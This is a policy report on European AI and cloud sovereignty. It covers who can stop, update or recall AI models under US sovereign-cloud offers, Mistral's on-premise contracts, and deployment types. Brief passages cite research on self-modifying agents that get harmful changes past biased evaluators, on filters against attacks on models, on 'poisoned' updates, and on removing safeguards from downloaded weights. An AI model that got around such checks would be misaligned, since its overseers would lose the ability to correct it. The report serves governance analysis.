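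Members of the European Parliament presented a report on the proposal on 11 November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). They want the act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own industry grow, as Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reports. A briefing from the Parliament's research service still listed the act as legislation in progress on 18 November. It notes that several European organisations support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Some European critics worry instead that the act will change too little. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), for example, argues that it will probably preserve the status quo.

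In December 2025, before the proposal appeared, the Council asked for common criteria to deal with the reach of other countries' laws beyond their borders "for highly critical use cases". The Commission's draft would go further by requiring at least level 1 for nearly all public cloud services.

The three institutions have agreed to finish negotiating by the end of 2027, and the European Commission expects the rules to take effect in early 2029. Governments would have to complete their first risk assessments by about then. Public bodies would have up to 12 months to change provider, so some could keep their current services until 2030.

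The Commission would then review the criteria at least every 18 months and could amend them itself, unless Parliament or the Council objected. It could use this power to exempt withdrawals made for safety reasons, or to tighten the rules on remote features, without proposing a new law.

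## What do American companies' sovereign offers leave in American hands?

American companies keep the most control over separate European clouds they own. They keep less when a European company runs their software, and least when a customer runs it with no outside connection. They write the software in every case, so an American order could stop them from repairing it even where they cannot switch it off.

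The table compares the main offers, largely as the companies describe them.

| Offer | Who runs it | Who decides on updates | Who could switch it off | How long it would run if the American supplier left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon's German subsidiaries | Amazon | Amazon | Indefinitely, by design |
| Microsoft's own European data centres | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | No figure; European partners would take over |
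| S3NS (Google technology) | S3NS, which Thales controls | S3NS | S3NS | 12 months, by Thales's pledge |
| Bleu (Microsoft technology) | A joint venture of Orange and Capgemini | Bleu | Bleu | Half a year or more, by Microsoft's estimate |
| Delos (Microsoft technology) | A subsidiary of SAP | Microsoft supplies them to Delos | Delos | No figure |
| Google's and Microsoft's disconnected products | The customer or its contractor | The customer | The customer, unless a licence expires | No figure |

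### Amazon's separate European cloud

Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, on 15 January 2026. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a German parent company with three German subsidiaries, which employ the staff, own the machines and hold the security certificates. The operating staff live and work in the EU, and Amazon is gradually moving to a workforce of EU citizens only. Amazon still owns the German companies. An advisory board oversees sovereignty matters, but three of its five members are Amazon employees, according to Amazon's launch announcement (2026).

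Julien Lépine, who represents AWS in France, testified under oath at a French National Assembly hearing in May 2026 that AWS makes many updates every day, and that the European engineers have all the source code and can maintain it themselves. The launch announcement describes narrower access, saying that authorised employees in the EU will have independent access to a copy of the code "in exceptional cases". Neither statement gives the European staff a right to refuse an update from the rest of Amazon.

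AWS's customer contract (2025) describes the cloud as designed to operate "independently and indefinitely" without any connection to machines outside the EU. This would help if someone cut the cables across the Atlantic, but it doesn't address an American order, which would go to Amazon, the owner of the German companies.

In its contract, AWS promises 12 months' notice before it closes the European cloud, unless the closure is "necessary to comply with law", in which case it promises only as much notice as is practicable. The clause does not specify which country's law. Arnaud David, AWS's public affairs director for France and the EU, told the French National Assembly that AWS could end the service only with 12 months' notice, but he did not mention the exception. The promise covers only the closure of the whole cloud, so it would not help an individual customer under sanctions. A similar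 exception lets Amazon change the German parent company's articles of association without the usual notice.

InfoQ (2026) reports that software specialist Sebastian Vogelsang publicly asked AWS what would prevent a remote kill switch, and that AWS did not answer. In a related discussion about orders for data, one commenter suggested that Amazon could tell the US government that its European staff had refused to break EU law. Sceptics replied that Amazon could disguise its commands or temporarily send American employees to Europe. Sending Americans would breach the contract, which allows only staff of AWS's EU companies to operate the cloud. Disguised commands would be harder to rule out because the staff receive so many updates.

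Amazon's control also has a safety benefit, because the company can quickly correct its own software in the European cloud. If another developer's model needed correcting, that developer would probably ask Amazon to withdraw or replace it, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The contract does not guarantee that any particular model will remain available.

### Microsoft's pledge to go to court

Microsoft relies more on promises than on separation for its own European data centres. In April 2025 it said that a board of European nationals would oversee them. It also promised to contest any government order to "suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe", in court if necessary, and to include this promise in its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission.

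If a court required Microsoft to suspend its services, European partners would take over. Microsoft promised to store copies of its code in Switzerland and give the partners the legal right to use them. Fortune reports that its president, Brad Smith, said the company would use these arrangements "if we ever find ourselves losing".

Timing is the weak point in this plan. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to obey the order of June 2026, and courts rarely work that fast. Unless a judge suspended such an order at once, Microsoft would have to stop the service before its challenge was heard. Once in force, an export control might also forbid Microsoft to release the code, so the partners would need access beforehand.

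The pledge may not cover smaller cutoffs. Sanctions against one person, such as the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, may not count as an order to cease cloud operations in Europe, and the court is neither a national government nor the Commission. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, told the French National Assembly that the company had also made resilience commitments to operators of critical services. She did not say whether these would protect an individual under sanctions.

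Nextcloud, a German competitor, compares the Swiss copy of the code to the keys of a fighter jet that comes without technicians, manuals or spare parts. Nextcloud has an interest in saying so, but the comparison is reasonable, because a partner would also need machines and engineers who already knew the code. In 2025 Microsoft was preparing its partners to take over the Bleu and Delos data centres, but for its own data centres it said only that it would "pursue arrangements".

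Google makes a similar offer to customers of its ordinary cloud. If it had to interrupt the service, it would give them access to its code so that their own engineers could keep the service running. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, Google Cloud's public affairs director in France, admitted at the hearing that this would not be simple. Few customers could run a cloud of that size.

### How S3NS receives Google's updates

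S3NS puts a European company between Google and the customer. Geraud de Lescazes testified that Google owns 5% of S3NS and has an observer on its board, with no vote or veto. Patience, an industry analyst, wrote in March that Google was "thought to hold about 20%", but the sworn figure is more reliable. Either figure would be within the French limit for a single foreign shareholder.

Google cannot itself install anything in the service. It places each update on a secure server in what S3NS calls a quarantine environment, which holds no customer data. According to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, S3NS opens each program file, checks it against a list of security criteria and compares how the new and old versions behave. It then decides whether to install the update for customers. S3NS can also read Google's source code, which helps its engineers understand what they are testing.

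S3NS updates about five million components a year, or nearly 14,000 a day, so automated tools must do most of the checking. They might well detect a new program that contacts a server in California, but they would be less likely to detect a deliberate flaw disguised as an ordinary mistake.

Inspection also takes time. Patience (2026) reports in *S3NS & Sovereignty* that S3NS used to take about six months to release a new Google service to customers and now expects to take about one month. Those figures include staff training and review by ANSSI, so they do not show how long customers wait for a security patch.

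Patches are more urgent. Cyrielle Chatelain, rapporteur of the French inquiry, cited an ANSSI estimate that attackers take five days on average to find and exploit an unpatched flaw, and said other specialists had told her 24 hours. Geraud de Lescazes said that S3NS can assign more engineers to an urgent patch, but Thales alone decides when to install it.

The same would apply to a dangerous model. If S3NS offered Gemini, Google's family of models, and researchers found that one version helped users make a weapon, Google could not withdraw it. Customers' safety would depend on how quickly S3NS installed a corrected version.

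### Bleu and Delos

Microsoft has no stake in Bleu, and Bleu's services have no physical connection to Microsoft's public cloud. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, told the French National Assembly that Bleu can run its service, support its customers and bill them without Microsoft. He also said he did not know the details of how Bleu had set up its system.

Delos serves the German public sector from German data centres with German staff. Heise online's *Despite dependency and data protection risks* reports that Microsoft is supposed to supply only software and updates, and that the German government sees Delos as a way to gain time in a crisis. When Delos Cloud (2024) announced its contracts with Microsoft and the IT company Arvato Systems, it planned to let public bodies evaluate the first services in early 2025 and Microsoft's office software later that year.

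According to a pro-open-source statement in the Bundestag lobby register, nobody can independently check the Microsoft software inside Delos. Personal data might leave through a maintenance connection or telemetry without the administration noticing. A well-run operator can reduce that risk by blocking and recording outgoing connections. A hidden fault in an update is harder to find without the source code. Microsoft says it gives ANSSI secure, read-only access to selected source code, which helps the French state but is less access than S3NS says it has from Google.

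### Installations with no outside connection

Google and Microsoft also sell disconnected installations. Geraud de Lescazes said that Google's version is popular in defence and finance, and joked that nobody can disconnect a system that is already disconnected. With Microsoft's product, Azure Local, the customer buys the machines from a reseller, owns them, and can run a local version of Microsoft's office software on them.

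The supplier can neither stop nor correct such a system remotely. Someone has to bring each update into the building and install it, and a busy or suspicious customer may put this off for months.

An expiring licence could still stop a disconnected system. *Europe's defence cloud reliance risks US 'kill switch,' think tank warns* (Desmarais) quotes a Swedish estimate that American cloud software would remain usable for up to 30 days after sanctions, until its licences ran out. The estimate concerns American cloud software in general, so a disconnected product may last longer. Before buying, a defence ministry should find out whether the software checks its licence and what happens if the licence can't be renewed.

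### Which frontier models are available

These sovereign services generally offer fewer advanced models than the ordinary clouds. Microsoft's ordinary cloud offers more than 11,000 models, including OpenAI's. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened with more than 90 services, including AI. Amazon's announcement listed the French developer Mistral AI as a launch partner but did not mention Anthropic, whose models Amazon sells in its ordinary European regions.

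In March 2026, S3NS customers could rent Nvidia processors and install models whose weights they already had. Google's platform for choosing and running models was due in the second half of the year, but at first only with open models, according to Patience. Gemini was to follow at an unspecified date.

Google does offer Gemini in its disconnected product. A ministry that wants Google's own model without a link to Google may therefore have to run that product itself, although using S3NS would be less work. Microsoft says customers can also use AI models in its disconnected environments, but at the French hearing de Bilbao did not say which ones.

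OpenAI's models may reach German officials through Delos. In September 2025 SAP and OpenAI announced OpenAI for Germany, a public-sector service that Delos would operate on Microsoft's Azure technology. They planned to launch it in 2026, but the announcement does not show that the service is now in use.

The most important detail for a German ministry would be where the model's weights are stored. If Delos held them on its own machines, OpenAI could not end the service with one instruction, although Delos would still need new versions from OpenAI and repairs from Microsoft. If Delos passed officials' questions on to machines that OpenAI or Microsoft ran, either company could cut the ministry off. Either way, the service would depend on two American companies, and an order to either one could damage it.

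### How long a service can last without its supplier

The published figures range from 30 days to "indefinitely", partly because they measure different things. The Swedish estimate covers how long licences last. AWS's claim covers whether its European cloud can operate without a connection, not whether the machines will ever need replacing. Geraud de Lescazes told the French National Assembly that Thales has publicly pledged to keep S3NS running for 12 months if there is a problem with updates.

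Limantour estimated that a system would remain reasonably safe for some number of half-years before the risk became serious. He reasoned that many traditional data centres already run without regular updates, and that an attack usually requires ten to twenty small steps, so defenders can often stop it by blocking one of them, even if they cannot repair the original flaw.

ANSSI's figure of five days could be compatible with this, though the two appear to conflict. Attackers may need only days to exploit a particular flaw, while a well-defended system survives many such flaws before one causes serious harm. Limantour's estimate is still optimistic for a ministry that foreign intelligence services are trying to enter, because those services have the time and skill to complete all the steps.

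None of these figures comes from a published test in which someone cut a service off from its American supplier. The German cybersecurity agency, BSI, wants providers to run such tests. In April 2026 it published criteria for cloud autonomy known as C3A. According to Souveraine Tech's *C3A, ou la défiance méthodique*, a French commentary, they call for:

- the ability to operate for 90 days without connections outside the EU
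- a test of disconnected operation every year
- a copy of the source code in the EU, renewed every 24 hours, with at least five versions kept
- engineers in Europe who can build and install emergency patches by themselves

The last requirement would matter most after 90 days. But even with the source code, S3NS would find it hard to write patches, because Google spends billions developing the software and S3NS has nearly 200 employees.

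AI models can also be harder to fix than ordinary software. Engineers who have a program's source code can often repair a faulty line, but to correct a model's behaviour they may have to train it further. That requires the weights, suitable data and considerable computing power, and the American developer may not have supplied all of these.

### The charge of "sovereignty washing"

Critics say companies use the word "sovereign" to sell services that remain dependent on the United States. Clara Chappaz, then the French digital minister, warned of "sovereignty washing" in April 2025, as Rudolph recounts. Cori Crider, who directs the Future of Technology Institute, a Brussels think tank, told Desmarais that the American companies' offers were "sovereign-washing" because sanctions would prevent the companies from updating their software. Borghem (2025), in *Analysis of Microsoft's new "European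 digital commitments"*, argues that Microsoft's promises look like action but don't solve the real problems. Borghem works for Cleura, a European cloud company that competes with Microsoft.

The companies reply, in part, that a general cutoff would ruin them. De Bilbao called the probability of a kill switch extremely low or even nonexistent, and said that using one would be suicidal for Microsoft given its investments in Europe. David cited a February 2026 Dutch justice ministry study that considered the events that could interrupt AWS's European cloud improbable. These are good reasons to doubt that Washington will cut off all of Europe, but weaker reasons to doubt that it will cut off one court, company or official, because that would do an American supplier very little harm.

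Philippe Latombe, who chaired the hearing, asked about Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who is under American sanctions. Geraud de Lescazes confirmed that Guillou could not open a Gmail account, even for private use. David said he could not answer because AWS's customers are mainly companies. De Bilbao offered to reply in writing.

Chavez concludes that no sovereign offer can prevent a cutoff, because a sanctions order overrides any contract that conflicts with it. He thinks the offers can still slow a cutoff down, make it harder to hide and give a European partner grounds to challenge it. For example, if Washington ordered Google to stop supplying S3NS, the service would keep running, Thales would soon notice that updates had stopped, and customers would have up to a year to move. Customers of Microsoft's own data centres might have only hours, though Microsoft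 has promised to sue.

The charge of sovereignty washing is therefore fairest when a company presents a promise as a guarantee, as David did with the 12 months' notice. It is less fair to S3NS, which Google cannot switch off, although Crider's point about updates applies to S3NS too.

The offers also protect customers against suppliers that act on their own initiative. Chavez gives the example of SpaceX, which limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service without any order from Washington. Microsoft's suspension of service to Nayara Energy may also have been partly the company's own decision. A contract can forbid a supplier to restrict service on its own initiative, and a European court can enforce the contract. But a clause that forbids any interruption would also stop the supplier from withdrawing a model it had found to be dangerous, unless the customer had agreed to an exception.

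## What control do European developers give up when they sell on-premise models?

Once a European developer delivers an on-premise model, it can no longer stop, correct or monitor the customer's copy on its own. It keeps contractual rights, including the right to demand that the customer delete the copy, but it needs the customer's cooperation or a court to enforce them. The French developer Mistral is the best case to examine because it publishes many of its standard terms, which differ in places from its advertising.

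### What Mistral promises

Mistral's homepage, *#1 in Sovereign AI*, carries the slogan "We make the models. You keep them." In July 2026 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, warned companies that suppliers of closed models retain their customers' data and compete with them. Stan (2026) points out in *Mistral CEO* that this advice steers customers to Mistral. Other European suppliers make similar arguments. The French computer maker Bull tells customers in *When a government you don't answer to can switch off your AI* that the withdrawal of Fable 5 set a precedent for the foreign kill switch.

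In September 2026, Mistral announced a partnership with Cloudera, an American company whose software manages large organisations' data. Mistral AI's announcement, *Cloudera and Mistral Partner for Sovereign Enterprise AI*, defines sovereign AI as keeping "data, intelligence, compute, and operations under the customer's control". This definition covers who runs the system but not where the suppliers come from. A bank in Milan could run Mistral's model inside Cloudera's software and meet the definition while still relying on an American company to repair that software. LeMagIT's *Mistral AI et Cloudera s'allient autour de l'IA privée* (2026) accordingly treats the alliance as mainly about private AI and says the talk of sovereignty needs qualification.

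### What a customer receives

Mistral sells Studio, its platform for building AI applications, in hosted and self-hosted versions. Customers who use the self-hosted version own and manage the machines, the network and the stored data, according to Mistral AI's *AI Studio*. Customers can also install Mistral's models, including its most advanced commercial ones, without the platform, and Mistral offers paid support for this.

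Mistral's documentation recommends running the weights with one of two serving programs, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM or the open-source vLLM. Another product, Forge, lets customers adapt a model to their own data. Mistral and Cloudera also promise installations with no outside connection.

Mistral also lets anyone download the weights of some models, most recently in October 2026 (Euronews, *Mistral releases latest AI model for download*, 2026).

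### The French armed forces and other customers

The French armed forces ministry is Mistral's most prominent customer for this kind of deployment. It notified Mistral of a three-year framework agreement on 16 December 2025 and announced it on 8 January 2026, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, oversees the agreement. The agency had already signed a preliminary accord with Mistral in 2025, which the ministry described as a step towards a strategic partnership.

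The agreement covers Mistral's models, software and services. Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* reports that the agreement is open to all the armed forces, the ministry's departments and affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service. Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (2026) describes the deployments as on-premises and private, and lists assistants and document-processing systems among the tools.

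The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether AMIAD may retrain the models by itself or how quickly it must install corrections. These terms will matter more if the models leave the data centre, because correcting a model inside a vehicle on operations would take longer than correcting one on a server in Paris. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (April 2026) lists robotics and embedded systems, meaning computers built into equipment, among the subjects of its joint research with AMIAD.

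Other public bodies have made smaller or less definite commitments:

- Luxembourg signed a strategic agreement with Mistral in 2025 to build government services on sovereign infrastructure. The cloud vendor nopex dates it to August, while Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*, from an investment research firm, gives June.
- The French economy ministry and the state's digital directorate agreed in November 2025 on how to manage a trial of the model Mistral Medium across several ministries, in the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025).
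- French universities were also testing Mistral in early 2026. A presentation for them, *MISTRAL ESR webconf du 10 fevrier 2026* (2026), sets out plans for a framework agreement on sovereign generative AI, with one supplier or several.

Mistral says that NATO and more than 20 national government entities use its products. Its customers also include the chip-equipment maker ASML and the bank BNP Paribas. Mistral says ASML now identifies certain faults 70% faster and BNP Paribas has cut its identity checks on clients from weeks to days. Mistral doesn't say how many of these customers hold the weights. Some may use its hosted service, where Mistral keeps the same central control that Anthropic had over Fable 5.

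### What customers may do with their copies

Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) forbids content related to weapons development, warfare and the operation of critical energy, transport and water infrastructure on Mistral's own platform, but expressly exempts products that run on a customer's or partner's machines. An army or a power company can therefore use Mistral's models on its own servers for work that Mistral would suspend it for doing on the platform. Audio models are an exception, because the on-premise terms apply the policy to them wherever they run.

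Mistral has a commercial reason for the exemption, since it could hardly sell to the French armed forces while forbidding military use. On-premise customers must still obey the law, but Mistral has given up its ability to see how they use their copies and most of its control over that use.

Customers who buy through a cloud company or reseller accept a separate contract, Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026). It allows them to turn off any filters on the model's answers, but they alone are then responsible for the results. It also forbids them to perform "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of the products. Read literally, the contract would let a hospital remove the filters but require it to get Mistral's permission before checking how easily an attacker could manipulate the model. Mistral may only want to protect its trade secrets, but the ban is unfortunate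 for safety because a customer that has adapted a model to its own data is best placed to find flaws that the adaptation introduced.

### Monitoring and updates

Mistral learns about on-premise use mostly by asking its customers. Its terms, which took effect in March, require customers with a limit on users, pages or machines to email a count of them every quarter (Mistral AI, 2026). Mistral may also inspect a customer's premises and computers once a year, with ten business days' notice, and order the destruction of unauthorised copies. Mistral would learn little from these licensing checks about whether someone was using a model to plan a cyberattack.

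The emails suggest that the software does not report usage automatically, but the contract leaves some doubt. It allows Mistral to compile statistics from "product usage events" and performance measurements without specifying how it would collect them from a customer's machines. The software cannot send this data if the installation is disconnected. If it is connected, the customer can ask what the software transmits and block anything else it tries to send.

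Developers may also be able to shut off some connected features remotely. Mistral's on-premise terms let it automatically block media companies that use its verified news feature for editorial work. This case is trivial, but it means a buyer who wants complete independence has to examine connected features as well as the model.

Mistral's on-premise terms do not commit it to providing newer models or correcting existing ones, and its partner contract expressly excludes any guarantee "that defects will be corrected". Customers can negotiate more in an order form or a support agreement, but Mistral does not publish these. A support agreement could oblige Mistral to supply a correction, but the customer would still have to install it.

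### Whether customers keep the models

Mistral's slogan is accurate for its openly licensed models but not for its commercial ones. A customer that bought a commercial model through a partner has seven days after its contract ends to destroy every copy, including models it has adapted, and certify that it has done so. Mistral advertises Forge with the line "The intelligence you create is uniquely yours", and under the partner contract customers own what they develop. But they must delete the working model that combines their development with Mistral's weights. Terms for direct customers may be more generous, depending on the order form.

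The partner contract also ends automatically if either the customer's or Mistral's agreement with the partner ends. Mistral's partners include Microsoft, Google and Amazon. *Mistral AI 力圖擺脫美國雲端依賴 搶攻歐洲主權AI市場* (葉, 2026), a report from Taiwan, notes that this contradicts Mistral's strategy. If the International Criminal Court bought a Mistral model through Microsoft and installed it on its own servers in The Hague, and the US then sanctioned the whole court, Microsoft would have to end its agreement with the court. The court's right to use the French model would end too, without anyone sending Mistral an order. The model would keep running, but the court would have a week to delete it or be in breach of contract.

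Buying directly from Mistral avoids that problem but does not remove all American influence. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms*, an archive of the company's general contract, quotes a clause from September 2026 that requires customers to comply with "applicable" sanctions and export laws, including those of the United States. The word "applicable" helps purely European customers, because American sanctions often do not bind them. But the partner contract also lets Mistral suspend a customer whose continued use could cause "risk or harm to Mistral AI". Mistral might regard a sanctioned customer as such a risk, because keeping one could lose it American customers and partners.

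ConductAtlas also reports that Mistral has made it harder to refuse new terms. Customers who objected to a change could previously keep the old version of the general contract for up to 12 months. Since September 2026, customers who object have had to stop using the products before most changes take effect. The on-premise terms from March had the same 12-month protection, so a buyer should check whether the current version still does.

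All these provisions limit the customer's legal rights, but not its technical ability to run the model. In a political crisis, a European government might keep running the model and argue about the contract later in a Paris court. It could not do that with a hosted American model, which would already have stopped working.

### If the developer is sanctioned, sold or bankrupt

A delivered copy should keep working after all three events. Mistral's public terms mention no technical licence check that would stop it, although a careful buyer would test this by disconnecting the system and moving its clock past the licence's expiry date. The French forces' copies would keep running if the United States sanctioned Mistral or if the company went bankrupt, but after a bankruptcy there might be nobody left who could improve them.

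If a developer were sold, the new owner could not access a disconnected copy of its model, but it would decide whether to develop the model further, what support to offer and whether to renew licences. This also concerns customers of Aleph Alpha, a developer from Heidelberg, Germany, that built its business around governments and companies wanting control over their own systems. An agency that chose Aleph Alpha because it was German has reason to check who owns the company at each contract renewal, and to ask for the right to keep and modify its copy of the model if the owner changes.

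Customers can reduce this dependence by learning to adapt the weights themselves. But they would still lack Mistral's training data and experience, and after two or three years without new versions their model would probably be far behind its competitors. On-premise delivery therefore protects a customer's current service much better than its access to future improvements.

### Recalling a dangerous copy

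The properties that keep an on-premise copy running in a crisis also prevent Mistral from recalling it. In *Build Enterprise Agents, Workflows & Apps in Mistral Studio*, Mistral promotes Mistral Large 4 for defensive cybersecurity. A model that can find flaws in its user's own software can also help attack other people's, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. If researchers found that a simple prompt made such a model produce working attacks, Mistral could fix its hosted service for everyone at once. For on-premise copies, it would have to write to each customer, send a new file and wait for the customer to install it.

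Mistral has given itself stronger contractual rights over models with "systemic risk", an EU category for the most capable general-purpose models. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025), which also bind on-premise customers, allow it to withdraw such a model if it reasonably determines that the risk has become unacceptable. It must normally give reasonable notice and try to provide an alternative. Customers must cooperate reasonably with safety measures and report serious incidents within 48 hours. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Additional Product Terms* shows that the September 2026 version still included the duties to cooperate and report.

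These clauses are useful because most customers don't want to run a dangerous model. A bank that receives a credible warning and a replacement will probably install it, perhaps within days. The clauses are much less useful with a customer that is slow, sceptical or unaware that an intruder is using its system. Mistral could sue, but that would take months. Its annual inspection might come too late, and a defence ministry might never have agreed to inspections.

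Incident reporting has a similar weakness because it depends on the customer noticing a problem. Mistral's terms also forbid customers from reporting a serious incident to the authorities themselves unless the law requires it. A regulator may therefore learn of a problem only if the customer notices it and tells Mistral, and Mistral then reports it.

Developers find it hardest to keep control when weights are stolen. Mistral delivers weights through its partners with a hidden watermark that lets it trace copies. It says the watermark does not let it access or use them. If thieves published weights from a ministry's server, Mistral might be able to work out which customer had lost them, but it could not delete the thieves' copies. Each on-premise customer adds another place where someone could steal the model, and Mistral has to rely on that customer's security.

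An American company that handed over its weights on the same terms would lose the same controls as a European one. Mistral is also a foreign supplier to a Dutch or Polish customer, and an on-premise copy protects that customer from an order from French authorities for the same technical reasons.

### Mistral's remaining American ties

Mistral depends on American chips. Its cloud service, Mistral Compute, runs on 18,000 Nvidia processors in a data centre south of Paris, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure*. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* describes plans for up to a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, which would require many more processors. An American export ban could therefore delay Mistral's new models, though installed machines would keep running.

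Mistral also depends increasingly on American money. *Microsoft's multibillion-dollar Mistral deal gives regulated industries European alternative to US-controlled AI* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Microsoft agreed in July 2026 to put billions of dollars into Mistral's European computing capacity. Nvidia is a partner in a planned AI campus in France, with the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the Emirati investor MGX, according to Sacra's *Mistral targeting European sovereign AI*. Nvidia and American venture capital firms have also bought shares in Mistral. A minority shareholder cannot order Mistral to cut off its customers, but the dependence on Microsoft may matter more. If Mistral needs Microsoft's money to build its next data centre, it has a reason to avoid offending Microsoft or the US government.

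The CLOUD Act may reach Mistral directly too, if it does enough business in the United States. Its partner contract sends disputes involving American customers to courts in California, and *Mistral AI*, an entry in the Europe Alternatives directory, lists an optional American connection point for its hosted models. An American prosecutor might therefore be able to demand data from Mistral's hosted service, even from servers in France. If a customer ran the model on-premise, Mistral would have almost nothing to hand over except what the customer had included in support requests.

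Mistral is nevertheless investing heavily in its own cloud, Mistral Compute. Sacra contrasts Mistral with Cohere, a Canadian developer that usually installs its models on customers' machines. When a customer moves from its own servers to Mistral Compute, Mistral can correct a dangerous model immediately, but it can also switch the model off.

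## In which kinds of deployment can a foreign developer still stop or update a model?

A foreign developer can stop a model without another company's help only while it runs the model itself. If an American cloud company runs the model, the developer has to ask that company to act, which took about four hours in June 2026. Once a European operator or the customer holds the weights, the developer can write a correction but cannot install it, and can only ask the holder to switch the model off.

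The table shows the status of each of the six controls in each of the five forms of deployment. "Kept" means the developer can use the control alone, "shared" means the developer and someone else must each do part of the work, and "lost" means the developer can only make a request.

| Deployment | Access | Weights | Updates | Licence | Monitoring | Support | Who can stop the copy at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
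| Developer's own service | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | The developer |
| US cloud's European region | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | The cloud company |
| US software run by a European operator | Lost | Lost | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | The operator |
| Disconnected installation | Lost | Lost | Shared | Shared | Lost | Shared | The customer |
| Weights delivered to the customer | Lost | Lost | Shared | Shared, or lost under an open licence | Lost | Shared | The customer |

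When a model runs in an American cloud company's European region, the developer decides whether to stop or update it, and the cloud company carries out the decision on its own machines. This division doesn't protect a European customer from the US government, because an order to either company would be enough to stop the model.

The row for European operators applies when the operator has the weights on its own machines. If the operator only forwards users' questions to the developer, the developer keeps all six controls, even if the seller calls the product sovereign. Monitoring counts as shared because the operator can inspect telemetry and send some of it to the developer. For example, the developer may learn that the model keeps crashing, but not what users asked it.

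Updates remain shared even in a disconnected installation, because the developer is usually the only organisation that can train a good correction.

### Stopping a copy

A hosted service checks each customer's credentials, such as a secret key, before it answers a request. The company running the service can end one customer's access by cancelling the credentials, or everyone's by taking the model off its machines. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, also describes milder steps: slowing a customer's requests, suspending a single workspace, or retiring one version of a model after giving notice. It finds that four companies offer some of these procedures. For example, a Google contract addendum sets out consent and revocation procedures for certain models, including Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

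None of these steps works on a copy that somebody else runs. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all such control over that copy. The holder can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds no way to recall every copy of a publicly released model, although hosting websites can take the files down, which hinders casual misusers. A recall would have to cover a very large number of copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, at more than 3 million a month.

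These works discuss weights that anyone can download. A developer that sells a model privately gives up less control. If it has thirty European customers, for example, it knows who they are, has a contract with each and can contact them all in a day, though any of them can still refuse to stop or update the model.

### Correcting a copy

Developers can correct a deployed model by changing its filters, its weights or the software around it. Changing the filters is usually quickest. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) describes a system in which engineers can rapidly release signatures, which are patterns that match known attacks. Filters that are themselves trained models take longer to update, because a new version may unexpectedly block customers' legitimate work. The engineers therefore run the new and old versions side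 by side, which also makes it easier to return to the old one.

Correcting the weights takes longer. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Changing the surrounding software can limit the damage in the meantime, for instance by removing a model's permission to send email. It can also make returning to an older model harder. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) notes that engineers may have to restore earlier versions of the data and components that the older model relied on. The paper also describes how companies first release a new model to a small fraction of users and compare the results. A developer can run this test across all the customers of its hosted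 service at once. A hospital with its own copy has far fewer users to test on, and it learns how the correction worked elsewhere only if someone tells it.

Customers have good reason to test a correction before they install it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) simulated AI agents that propose changes to themselves. When the evaluator was strongly biased in favour of the changes, a naive acceptance rule led to harm in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, while the paper's stricter rule led to harm in none. With a milder bias, neither rule caused harm. A European operator that delays an update for two days to test it may therefore be acting responsibly, even though its users remain exposed to the old flaw in the meantime.

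The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the host of a closed model can apply a fix for everyone, whereas developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. For example, a small company that downloaded a model a year ago may never hear about the update.

### Claude on the Pentagon's systems

A dispute in the United States has produced unusually detailed evidence about what a developer can do to a copy of its model that someone else runs. In March 2026 the US defence department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to drop its contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. A senior official, Emil Michael, wrote that Anthropic might "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation. European ministers have a similar fear that American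 companies could disable the models they supply.

Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it had no such switch (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). It gave more detailed evidence in the parallel California case, which the government did not rebut. Anthropic said that once it supplies a model to the department or one of the department's main contractors, it cannot access, alter or shut down that copy, or see what users ask. Its contract bans certain uses, but it has no technical means of enforcing the ban.

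The government then changed its argument. Michael's first statement to the court, on 17 March, warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions, and the government later argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update. On 27 August the California judge ruled the designation unlawful, finding no basis for expecting sabotage. She noted that many suppliers of military software could try to hide unwanted functions in an update.

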